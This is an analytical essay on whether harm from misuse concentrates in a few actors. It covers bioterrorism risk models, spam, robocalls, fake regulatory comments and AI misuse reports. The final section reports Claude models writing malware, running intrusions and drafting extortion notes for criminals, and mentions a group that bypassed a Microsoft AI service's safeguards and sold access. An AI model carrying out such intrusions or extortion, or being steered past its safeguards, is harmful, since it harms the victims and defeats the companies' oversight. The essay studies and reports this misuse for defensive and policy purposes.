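He acknowledges exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, of posting the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. His case does not fit the expectation that the danger will come from untrained outsiders. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of debates about synthetic biology, criticises the habit of treating government, university and company laboratories as legitimate by definition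 and looking for malice only outside them.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. Threats of punishment do not deter them, and a large enough population will include some. They can do little while mass destruction is difficult, but if it became easy, very few of them would be enough to cause it. The philosopher Toby Ord argued similarly, in an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, that wider access could make the pool of capable people thousands or millions of times larger. That article is part of a series that disputes leading estimates of such risks.

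Much of the argument's force comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass death, regardless of education. A country with 200,000 biology PhDs and 300 million people without such training would then have 0.2 experts and 300 novices with that motive. Making the novices as capable as the experts would multiply the number of people with both the motive and the ability by about 1,500. But this calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to have the motive, and that everyone who wants to cause mass death would try to do it.

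Amodei himself raises the second problem, which is that bad actors may not use the means available to them. He calls it the "best objection" to his view and says he has rarely heard it. Biological weapons could infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people and do not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent men and groups. An attack would take months of work even with an AI system giving instructions, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

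*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a GovAI report, uses case studies of terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how long would-be attackers persist. It estimates that of the people who spend a month on a bioterrorism project, about 32% would carry on for three months, 16% for six and 4% for two years. The median survey answers implied that, among science graduates, those who kept going for at least six months accounted for about 85% of the chance of success. Most of the risk therefore comes from the few who persist. AI would substantially change this only if it made success possible within the three to six months that less committed people are willing to spend.

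Amodei nevertheless regards a lack of interest or patience as "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed people can change for no apparent reason, and ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have prepared carefully over long periods. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years. In the at-least-one formula, a lack of interest or patience lowers p without making it zero, and N could be very large.

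### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti's report estimates how often individuals and groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, would cause an epidemic, which it defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies the number of people with the necessary education and money by their chance of producing a virus in a laboratory, their chance of overcoming the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the yearly chance that they try, and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

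In the hypothetical AI scenario, a future system enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory and produces workable attack plans. (A trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from a mid-2025 model.) In this scenario, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, which the report equates to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

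The group totals below come from multiplying Righetti's central estimates, so they add up to slightly more than the simulated totals of 89,000 and 981,000.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Capable today | 20,000 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Capable with AI | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
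| Yearly attempts per million capable people, today | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yearly attempts per million capable people, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Share of risk today | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of risk with AI | 21% | 61% | 18% |

On these estimates, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk today, while people without a doctorate account for nearly four-fifths of it in the AI scenario. This supports the view that wider access would shift most of the danger from a few experts to a larger group with less training, but not the idea that the larger group is more malicious. Righetti assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt an attack, because they know the option exists and have a better chance of success. The risk therefore rises only sevenfold when the number of capable people rises elevenfold.

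Amodei expects the opposite, with more malice among people who lack the skill. The two views are partly about different things, since Amodei is describing the wish to kill and Righetti's rate measures how many people would put at least a month's work into this particular method. That number depends on whether they expect the method to succeed, and a novice who wants to kill may never consider a virus until an AI system makes it look feasible. The report therefore doubles the novices' rates in the AI scenario. Without the doubling, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7%.

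The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. Experts disagreed about how many novices could do the laboratory work, and the report describes the proportion who would try as especially hard to estimate.

### A short record

Biological attacks have been rare even though many people have relevant training, so evidently few trained people want to carry one out. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University estimated that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

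We can learn less from the record about how small p is. If something has never happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose 89,000 people had been capable for twenty years and none had tried. Those 1.78 million person-years without an attempt would be compatible with any rate from zero to about 1.7 attempts per million capable people a year. With 981,000 capable people, the chance of at least one attempt in a year could then be anywhere from zero to 81%.

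Public records also miss attempts that fail early or the police keep quiet. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts interviewed for the report believed that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it.

Another approach ignores the number of capable people and extrapolates from the size of past attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses earlier research which found that an attack with chemical or biological weapons becomes about three times less likely with each tenfold increase in deaths. Extrapolating from this gives any single attack about a one in 70,000 chance of killing more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year and one in ten of these catastrophes leads to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about one in 700,000.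 Sotos's model, with 180,000 capable people and a P of one in ten million, gives a yearly chance of nearly 2% that civilisation ends.

Extinction is a more extreme outcome than the end of a civilisation, but most of that enormous gap comes from the difference in methods. The extrapolation, which its source calls "naive", assumes that future attackers will have the same tools as past ones, whereas Sotos assumes the existence of a weapon that nobody has ever had.

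### Attackers who are alike, or who copy each other

The formulas so far treat people as independent and p as known and constant, and neither assumption is safe. Sotos argues that letting P vary around an average would only make survival less likely. That is true if people differ from one another and the mix is known, as with the ten dangerous people among ten million. But survival becomes more likely if the uncertainty is about a rate that everyone shares. Suppose p is equally likely to be two in ten million or zero, so that the average is still one in ten million. With ten million capable people, the chance of an attack in the first year is 43% instead of 63%. Over ten years it is about 50% instead of nearly 100%, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will ever attack. Ten years without an attack would also be strong evidence that p was zero. A model that uses a single best guess for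 p leaves this out and overstates the risk over long periods.

Attackers also influence each other. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and Righetti suggests that heavy news coverage or a first bioterrorist attack could prompt a similar wave. If attacks came only in clusters of five but still averaged one a year, the chance of any attack in a given year would be 18%, compared with 63% if attacks were independent. A year with an attack would be far worse, because hospitals and investigators would face five at once. If copycats only add to attacks that would have happened anyway, the chance of a first attack stays the same and total harm rises.

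Attackers' abilities may also not be independent if they use the same AI system. A way around a popular model's safeguards would simultaneously increase the abilities of everyone who learned of it, and fixing the flaw would reduce their abilities together.

The steps of a single attack are also related. Someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable or persistent than most, and so more likely to overcome the practical obstacles. Multiplying the average success rates for the two stages would underestimate that person's chances, and Righetti raised the estimates for novices to correct for this. Sandberg and Nelson's model captures some of this effect through power, since a more powerful actor has a better chance at every step.

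### States and groups

Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. That choice is sensible for studying AI's effect, but it doesn't show that lone attackers are the greatest danger. Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the paper on risk chains, write that AI companies and the researchers around them concentrate too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" model and leave threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*).

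Past spending suggests how widely these actors' resources differ. Righetti cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on biological weapons and Aum Shinrikyo about $60 million on all its weapons of mass destruction. The lone attackers in the report have between $10,000 and $1 million. There are only about two hundred states, so cheaper expertise can't add millions of them to N, and the at-least-one formula is little help in estimating the risk they pose. That risk depends on a state's intentions and on what AI adds to a programme that already employs experts. Most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, and Amodei is probably "substantially more" worried about powerful actors using AI to seize or hold power than about individuals using it to destroy.

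People's views on who is likely to cause a catastrophe affect which defences they favour. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the future risk to numerous, poorly resourced people, so it favours screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening safeguards on AI systems. Montague, who thinks such people can't cause a global catastrophe, would rather have intelligence agencies look for the large research programmes that could.

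## Bulk email, robocalls and fake public comments

Researchers have almost no data on would-be bioterrorists but billions of messages from spammers. Email, internet telephony and online comment forms each cut the cost of sending one more message to almost nothing, years before language models became widely available. In each case, someone later worked out how many messages a single operation or person had sent.

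### Spam measured from the inside

Until 2008, nobody outside the spam business had good figures on how often a message led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, got them by taking over part of Storm, a working botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Some of the computers sent the spam, and others relayed orders from a very small number of master servers. The researchers ran eight infected machines of their own as relays and altered the orders that passed through them. The spam then went out as the criminals intended, except that the links led to harmless copies of their websites.

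One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. In 26 days, the part of it that the researchers could see sent 347,590,389 messages, according to InternetNews' *Spam Not So Profitable?*. These brought 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million messages. The orders would have been worth $2,731.88. Herley's example of a bulk attack uses rounded figures from this campaign. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole network may have been taking in about $7,000 a day. They warned others not to apply their conversion rate elsewhere, and 28 sales is a small basis for any estimate.

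Spam-sending services charged a little under $80 per million messages at the time. Hiring one for this campaign would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what the campaign earned. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves, and that their main expense was the equivalent of two or three good programmers. If so, only people who had built a botnet could send spam at a marginal cost near zero, and the fixed cost of building one kept out casual spammers, who would have lost money paying the retail price.

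Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 lost for each dollar collected. In an earlier version of the paper, Reiley and Rao calculated that this ratio was three times as high as the one for car theft. Because they compared American costs with worldwide revenue, the true ratio was probably higher.

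Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains that the harm from spam consists of the time people spend on messages that get past the filters and the money firms spend on keeping spam out. A spammer can therefore do a lot of harm while almost always failing. Stealing from bank accounts is different, because a wrong guess at a password does the customer no harm.

### Five billion phone calls

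The largest illegal robocall operation the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has ever investigated sold vehicle service contracts by passing them off as car warranties. According to the FCC (2023), it made more than five billion calls to more than 500 million phone numbers in three months of 2021, or about ten calls per number and 55 million calls a day. The calls played a recorded message, so their volume hardly depended on how many hours people worked.

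The FCC order imposing the fine attributes the scheme to "numerous individuals" and names three of them. Two of the central figures, Roy Cox and Aaron Jones, had already been banned from telemarketing for life after lawsuits by the Federal Trade Commission and the state of Texas. The enterprise called people on the national Do Not Call Registry and disguised itself with more than a million caller ID numbers.

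The fine was $299,997,000, or about six cents a call. The companies did not respond when the FCC proposed it, and the previous record fine for robocalls was still uncollected then, according to EPIC's *FCC Proposes $300 Million Fine for Car Warranties Robocall Scam*. The five billion calls are good evidence of how much one operation can do, but without a total for all robocalls, we can't tell what share comes from the biggest operations.

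### One student and an industry

US agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and anyone can file one online for free. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

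Two sources accounted for about 90% of the fake comments. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, about 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by the largest broadband companies, which wanted the rules repealed. About 7.7 million came from one 19-year-old college student in California, who wanted to keep the rules and used software to file comments under invented names.

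The industry campaign needed more people. The broadband companies paid "lead generation" firms, which are supposed to find willing supporters and collect their details, but the firms often made up the consent. The Attorney General's report, as reposted in beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021), opens with a comment submitted under the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. The office did not find that the broadband companies themselves had broken New York law, according to Law&Crime. Three of the firms had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns, and fraud in those campaigns produced over a million fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures, according to the press release reprinted by 100percentbronx (2021).

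The student's comments made up 35% of the whole docket and 43% of the fakes, an unusually clear case of one extreme user outweighing all the typical ones. How much harm the student did is less clear. The two big sources of fakes pushed in opposite directions, and the FCC repealed the rules anyway. An agency is not supposed to count comments as votes, so additional comments may have stopped making much difference long before the student's millionth.

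Officials and journalists do sometimes count comments, though. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a way to inflate the number without writing anything. Until September 2026, the federal comment website asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, and added the answer to the public total. The site accepted any number up to 999,999. When Marcum and Haddad tried it, one docket's count went from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants as a sign of public interest, but the true figure was about 164,000.

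### Comment campaigns in the age of language models

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged people to replace gas heaters with electric ones. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, sent through CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls AI-powered advocacy. Agency insiders believed the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

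The headline overstates the evidence. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, by Takemura, reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. The company says it approached more than half a million people, and if so, a genuine response rate of about 4% would account for all the emails. The board had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. But if the emails did sway the board, which was split by two votes, they had more effect than the 22 million messages sent to the FCC.

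A Japanese consultation on energy policy gives a better idea of who files in bulk. The ministry in charge found that 46 people had each sent at least ten comments, and believed that they had used generative AI. Together they sent 3,940 comments, about a tenth of the total, and the most prolific sent 457. These figures come from nishio's (2025) summary of a newspaper report. Although the 46 averaged 86 comments each, everybody else still sent about nine-tenths of the comments.

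*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists the same consultation among 84 possible cases of AI-driven surges from 11 countries. Officials or another reputable source had attributed each surge to the public's use of AI. A few cases involved organised hostile campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations, and some involved people seeking benefits with fake medical certificates. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, who used a chatbot to write a complaint, an objection to a tax valuation or a lawsuit that they might previously have given up on. Submissions became longer or more complicated in nine cases out of ten, and some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

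These surges are evidence against the claim. The strain came largely from people in the middle of the ranking, who meant no harm and filed once or twice, much as sports betting grew when it became easy. Schmitz and colleagues can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some began before ChatGPT appeared. They judged the strain so far to be moderate.

The net neutrality docket was an extreme case, and many comment periods seem unaffected by fakes. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two technical FCC proceedings through an AI detector, which classed 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Neither proceeding had attracted a mass campaign, so one would least expect fakes there. In *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, commenters address specific provisions and bring specialised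 knowledge about a third of the time. Its findings contradict the common belief that low-quality input swamps comment periods.

### Filters and shutdowns

Filtering did most to make email usable again. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists and checked what arrived. About one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached a Gmail inbox and one in 58,000 a Yahoo inbox, while Hotmail let none through. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through about one in 760. Blacklists, which tell mail servers to refuse messages from known sources of spam, also worked fast. Of 40,864 infected machines, 81% appeared on one such list. Machines that were not yet listed when they received their instructions were typically added within an hour and a half.

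Filtering is well suited to harm done by volume because nobody has to find spammers or persuade them to stop. But spammers responded to better filters by varying their messages and sending more of them, so other people's equipment had to carry and discard the extra mail, which recipients didn't see. Many small mail domains had no effective defence, and Reiley and Rao think that economies of scale in fighting spam helped to concentrate email among a few large providers.

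Shutdowns reduced spam more sharply. In November 2008 two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian company that hosted the control servers of several large botnets. Estimates of the immediate fall in worldwide spam ranged from about half to three-quarters, but by the following spring the volume had returned to roughly its previous level. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) mentions that in 2009 global email traffic fell by a third after the authorities stopped one big spammer.

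Such falls are strong evidence of concentration, because removing one firm or one offender could not have had that effect if spam had come from many independent senders. In McColo's case, the concentration was in hosting, which several botnets had shared. Their operators were still free to find another host, and spam later recovered.

The warranty calls ended in a similar way. In 2022 the FCC told all US phone companies to stop carrying traffic associated with certain members of the enterprise, and the calls fell by 99%. The order required only the phone companies to cooperate, not the offenders, as lifetime bans had. The FCC's figure covers only this type of call, so other scams may have replaced some of them.

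### The banks behind the pills

A spammer can replace a lost website within minutes for a few dollars, but a merchant account that accepts credit cards is much harder to replace. *Click Trajectories* (2011), by many of the researchers who had infiltrated Storm, traced what happened after someone clicked on a spam link. The researchers bought goods to see which banks took the payments, and found that three banks handled the money for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and fake luxury goods in the study.

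The spammers and their websites were scattered around the world, but nearly all of them depended on the same chokepoint to collect money. Rao and Reiley recommended interfering with payments at such points, in a passage quoted in dotat.at's *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*. They thought this would make many campaigns unprofitable, even though sending a million messages by then cost only $20 to $50. *Priceless* (2012), by some of the same researchers as *Click Trajectories*, found that this could work in practice. When trademark owners complained to the card networks, banks closed merchants' accounts, and some spam-advertised shops struggled to take any payments.

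This remedy reaches only people who sell something. The student who filed 7.7 million comments had no customers and needed no bank.

### A price or a name on every message

To make each email cost something to send, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) that a sender's computer should solve a small puzzle for each message. Others suggested charging postage. The pharmacy campaign earned $7.86 per million messages, so in theory a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have wiped out its entire revenue. Someone who sends 10,000 emails a year would have paid only ten cents.

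Neither version caught on. Postage required a way to collect tiny payments across the whole internet, and no provider could realistically refuse unstamped mail until nearly everyone used stamps. Botnets also send from other people's computers, so the owners would have been charged for the spam. Botnets weaken puzzles too. If each puzzle took ten seconds, an infected computer could still send 8,640 messages a day, while a charity with a million subscribers would need 116 days of computing time to send one newsletter. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton concluded in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that puzzles hard enough to discourage spammers would put an unacceptable burden on legitimate senders.

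A price per item is fairest when a few people send nearly everything, since everyone else then pays almost nothing. But most people who file court claims or information requests file very few, so a fee large enough to reduce the numbers falls mainly on them. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded to 14 of the 84 surges by making it harder to file, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests. The researchers warn that such barriers deter poorer and more vulnerable people most, and may not deter hostile filers.

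They would rather see agencies verify identity, which allows a limit on the number of submissions per person. That limit would have held each of the Japanese filers to a few comments. It would also have stopped the student, whose supporters did not exist, but it would have been less effective against firms that use real people's details. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) takes a milder approach and would require mass comments to be labelled in a form that both people and computers can read.

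Phone companies have tried something similar with caller authentication. The company where a call begins vouches for the caller's right to use the number by attaching a digital signature, which the company that delivers the call checks. US rules required large carriers to use this system on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2021. The warranty calls were still going out a year later, when the FCC ordered carriers to block them. Smaller carriers had more time to comply, and the signatures don't work on older parts of the network. The more basic problem is that a signature shows only that the caller has a right to use the number, so a fraudster can rent a real number and pass the check. Authentication makes calls easier to trace, but that helps only if somebody acts on the result.

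### What disapproval achieved

Hardly anyone has ever approved of spam. In 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement for their immigration services to thousands of online discussion groups at once. Furious users sent the lawyers' internet provider so many complaints that its computers crashed repeatedly, and it closed the lawyers' account. The anger did not deter Canter and Siegel, who wrote a book about how to make a fortune by such methods.

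Disapproval has helped spam filters in much the same way. Conversable Economist explains that when many people mark a message as spam, the software learns to look for others like it. A million users who each spend a few seconds reporting spam can therefore provide a defence that works even against a sender who doesn't care what they think. Disapproving of the people who bought from spammers would not have been enough, because Storm's campaign could carry on with one customer in 12.4 million.

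The largest effect of social disapproval may be the spam it prevents. The United States has roughly six million businesses with employees. If only 1% of them emailed every address in the country once a month, each address would receive about 2,000 messages a day. Most firms don't do this, partly because the law restricts it and partly because it would anger customers. Nobody has measured how much of that restraint comes from disapproval and how much from law or filters. But the fact that a few shameless people send most spam is consistent with norms having held back far more potential senders. If those norms collapsed, the typical business's behavior would matter a great deal.

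### The offenders who get counted

Investigators tend to notice large offenders, so a collection of their cases will make harm look more concentrated than it is. Someone who filed fifty fake comments in 2017 was much more likely to escape attention than someone who filed 7.7 million, and the FCC is more likely to build a case against a caller who made five billion calls than one who made five thousand. The possible error is limited for the net neutrality docket, where the total number of comments is known, but not for robocalls. Even if every other comment on the docket had been a fake from a different person, the student would still have filed 35% of the fakes.

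The evidence on surges in government services may be skewed in another direction. Officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter more easily than they can spot a program filling in short forms, so Schmitz and colleagues probably heard more about the letter writers. Researchers can get a more complete picture where they can count every account's output, as some have done for false news on social media.

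In all these cases, the harm comes from volume. A spam filter that lets only one message in 14,600 reach the inbox is excellent, and so is a 99% fall in robocalls, although 1% of 55 million calls a day is still 550,000. Neither rate would be good enough if a single act could cause the harm. The number of spammers also doesn't show how many people would attempt such an act, because spammers depend on living customers.

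## What AI companies and investigators have observed

Kanich and colleagues could count spam because they had infiltrated the network that sent it. Companies that run AI systems can similarly observe misuse of their own services because every request passes through their servers. They publish some of what they find, and security firms also report what they recover from files that offenders leave behind. These reports describe individual offenders in detail but rarely show what share of the total harm each one caused.

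### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to classify what each account had done. Most of the account holders wanted help preparing attacks. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Anthropic's Claude models to write malware. Only 54 used them for "lateral movement", which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

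The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage was or might have been done. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers also began asking for less help with phishing and more with finding user accounts inside a network, which implies that they had already broken in. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled.

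Some of the rise may have other causes. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify them, and users who do more tend to leave more detail. Anthropic also released better models during the year. Since the score includes the model's contribution, the same person making the same request could have scored higher in the second half.

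The score can't show how concentrated the harm was. The average was 46.8, about half the maximum, so an operation that did a thousand times as much damage as the average one could score only about twice as high. Guru and colleagues designed the score to show defenders which cases need attention, and say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone who writes working malware but has no known victims can score highly.

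One group did reach 100, a state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Unlike them, it had software that let Claude carry out most stages of an intrusion by itself, with people stepping in at a few key moments. A company that looked for its worst users by counting requests or techniques might have missed this group.

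### How much skill still matters

If AI let anyone do what an expert can do, skill would hardly matter, and the harm people did would depend mainly on how much they wanted to do. Guru and colleagues found some support for this, as the correlation between an account holder's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

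Talos, Cisco's security research group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026. Its researchers collected logs of offenders' conversations with AI systems and judged that prior skill largely determines what a person achieves. One novice got a model to write software that floods websites with traffic to knock them offline. The novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, but understood little of the code and had to keep persuading the model to help. At the other extreme, the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus could fully automate an intrusion, from the first survey of a target to lasting access. They broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

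Effort did not make up for a lack of skill. Another operator, who may have been doing legitimate security testing some of the time, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none of them worked. A French-speaking operator of middling ability did better by attacking many targets at once. The target list named 9,180 machines, and the stolen files that Talos recovered came from 54 of them. A success rate of about 0.6% would be too low for someone targeting one particular company, but it may be enough for someone who will take passwords from anybody.

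The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Anthropic's score depends heavily on what a person asked for and how much the model helped, and an unskilled person can ask for something very advanced. Talos looked at whether the result worked. But its conclusion is a judgement from case studies, and it did not publish a count of how many skilled and unskilled offenders succeeded.

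If Talos is right, the people who do the most harm have both the desire and the skill, and a committed novice may be little more than a nuisance. That could change quickly, because in the second half of the year Anthropic reported on, more people with low or moderate skill were using Claude during live intrusions as well as to prepare for them.

### One operator, many victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude searched for ways in, helped to collect passwords and copy files, and sorted the stolen data by what it might be worth. It then used each victim's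 financial records to suggest a ransom and wrote a threatening note to match.

Most of the demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. If 17 organisations each received one in that range, the total would be about $1.3 million to $8.5 million. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. The criminal had a model search real victims' files, much as Carlini and colleagues had done with the Enron emails. Reading those files would once have taken several accomplices.

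The second case involved much less skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in a little over five weeks. Some organisations owned several firewalls, so there were fewer than 600 victims. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write software, draw up plans and suggest what to do next inside a victim's network. AWS thought that so much custom software would normally point to a well-resourced team of developers.

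The attacker didn't need a new flaw in the firewalls because their owners had left the login pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords. Florêncio and Herley had argued that people can get away with carelessness if they are careless in different ways. These owners had all made the same mistakes, so one program could find them.

This attacker usually failed against better defences. The attacker recorded patched systems and closed ports in their own notes, and AWS saw that they repeatedly moved on to easier targets instead of persisting. Someone like this is committed to profiting from crime, but not to attacking any particular victim. A second login step would therefore have protected an individual organisation very well, but the total number of break-ins might hardly have changed until the attacker ran short of poorly protected targets.

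The third case is a fraud on music streaming services, which pay royalties according to how often people play a song. Michael Smith uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated tracks, according to Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* that Smith had up to 10,000 automated accounts playing them at a time. The accounts produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him that October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Conspiracy requires at least two people, so Smith had some help.

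AI generated only the songs in this scheme, and ordinary automation played them. Having many songs mattered because 80.9 million plays a month would have made a handful of tracks by an unknown musician look like worldwide hits. Spread evenly over 200,000 tracks, a round number chosen for illustration, the same plays come to about 400 a month per track. Without AI, someone would have had to record or buy all those tracks.

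Smith collected just over $8 million from billions of plays, less than half a cent per play. The money came from a pool that pays real musicians, so the loss was spread over many people, few of whom could have noticed it. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that a music distributor flagged the plays as abuse in March 2018 and threatened that October to withdraw the releases. Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy", and the payments continued for years. Royalties pass through a few distributors and streaming services, so fraudulent payments can be stopped there, but only if someone acts.

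We don't know what share of the total abuse any of these cases represents. For example, we don't know how many other people were using Claude to extort organisations in the summer of 2025, or how much of the world's fraudulent streaming came from other people. The cases are good evidence that one person or a very small group can now do the work of a large team, but weak evidence that a few such people do most of the harm.

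### Offenders who equip other people

Some committed misusers increase harm by making misuse easier for others. Anthropic's 2025 report describes people who sold AI-written ransomware and a service that created false identities. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes a group called Storm-2139 that bypassed the safeguards on a Microsoft AI service and sold access to others, with instructions for making fake sexual images of celebrities.

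Such sellers make it harder to rank users by harm. Suppose one person sells a tool to 500 others, who each use it to defraud two people. The harm is extremely concentrated if the seller is responsible for all 1,000 victims, but spread evenly among 500 fairly casual offenders if the buyers are. Banning the seller might prevent much of the harm either way, at least until the buyers found another supplier. But the seller would then matter because many people depend on the tool, and the seller might have no strong wish to hurt anyone.

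Neves is particularly concerned about sales to violent extremists, who still use AI far less skilfully and widely than cybercriminals do. Some people are both extremists and cybercriminals. In online groups devoted to violence and sexual extortion, Neves found sellers advertising AI tools that buyers could use, without knowing how they worked, to expose people's private details and control malware on a victim's computer.

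### Propaganda that few people noticed

Cheap production has achieved less in propaganda. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also used ChatGPT to mass-produce social media comments. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these comments appeared to draw little attention.

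The Russian campaign relied more on people. Its operators set up a research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the centre published seemed to be the staff's own research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of the campaign's claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

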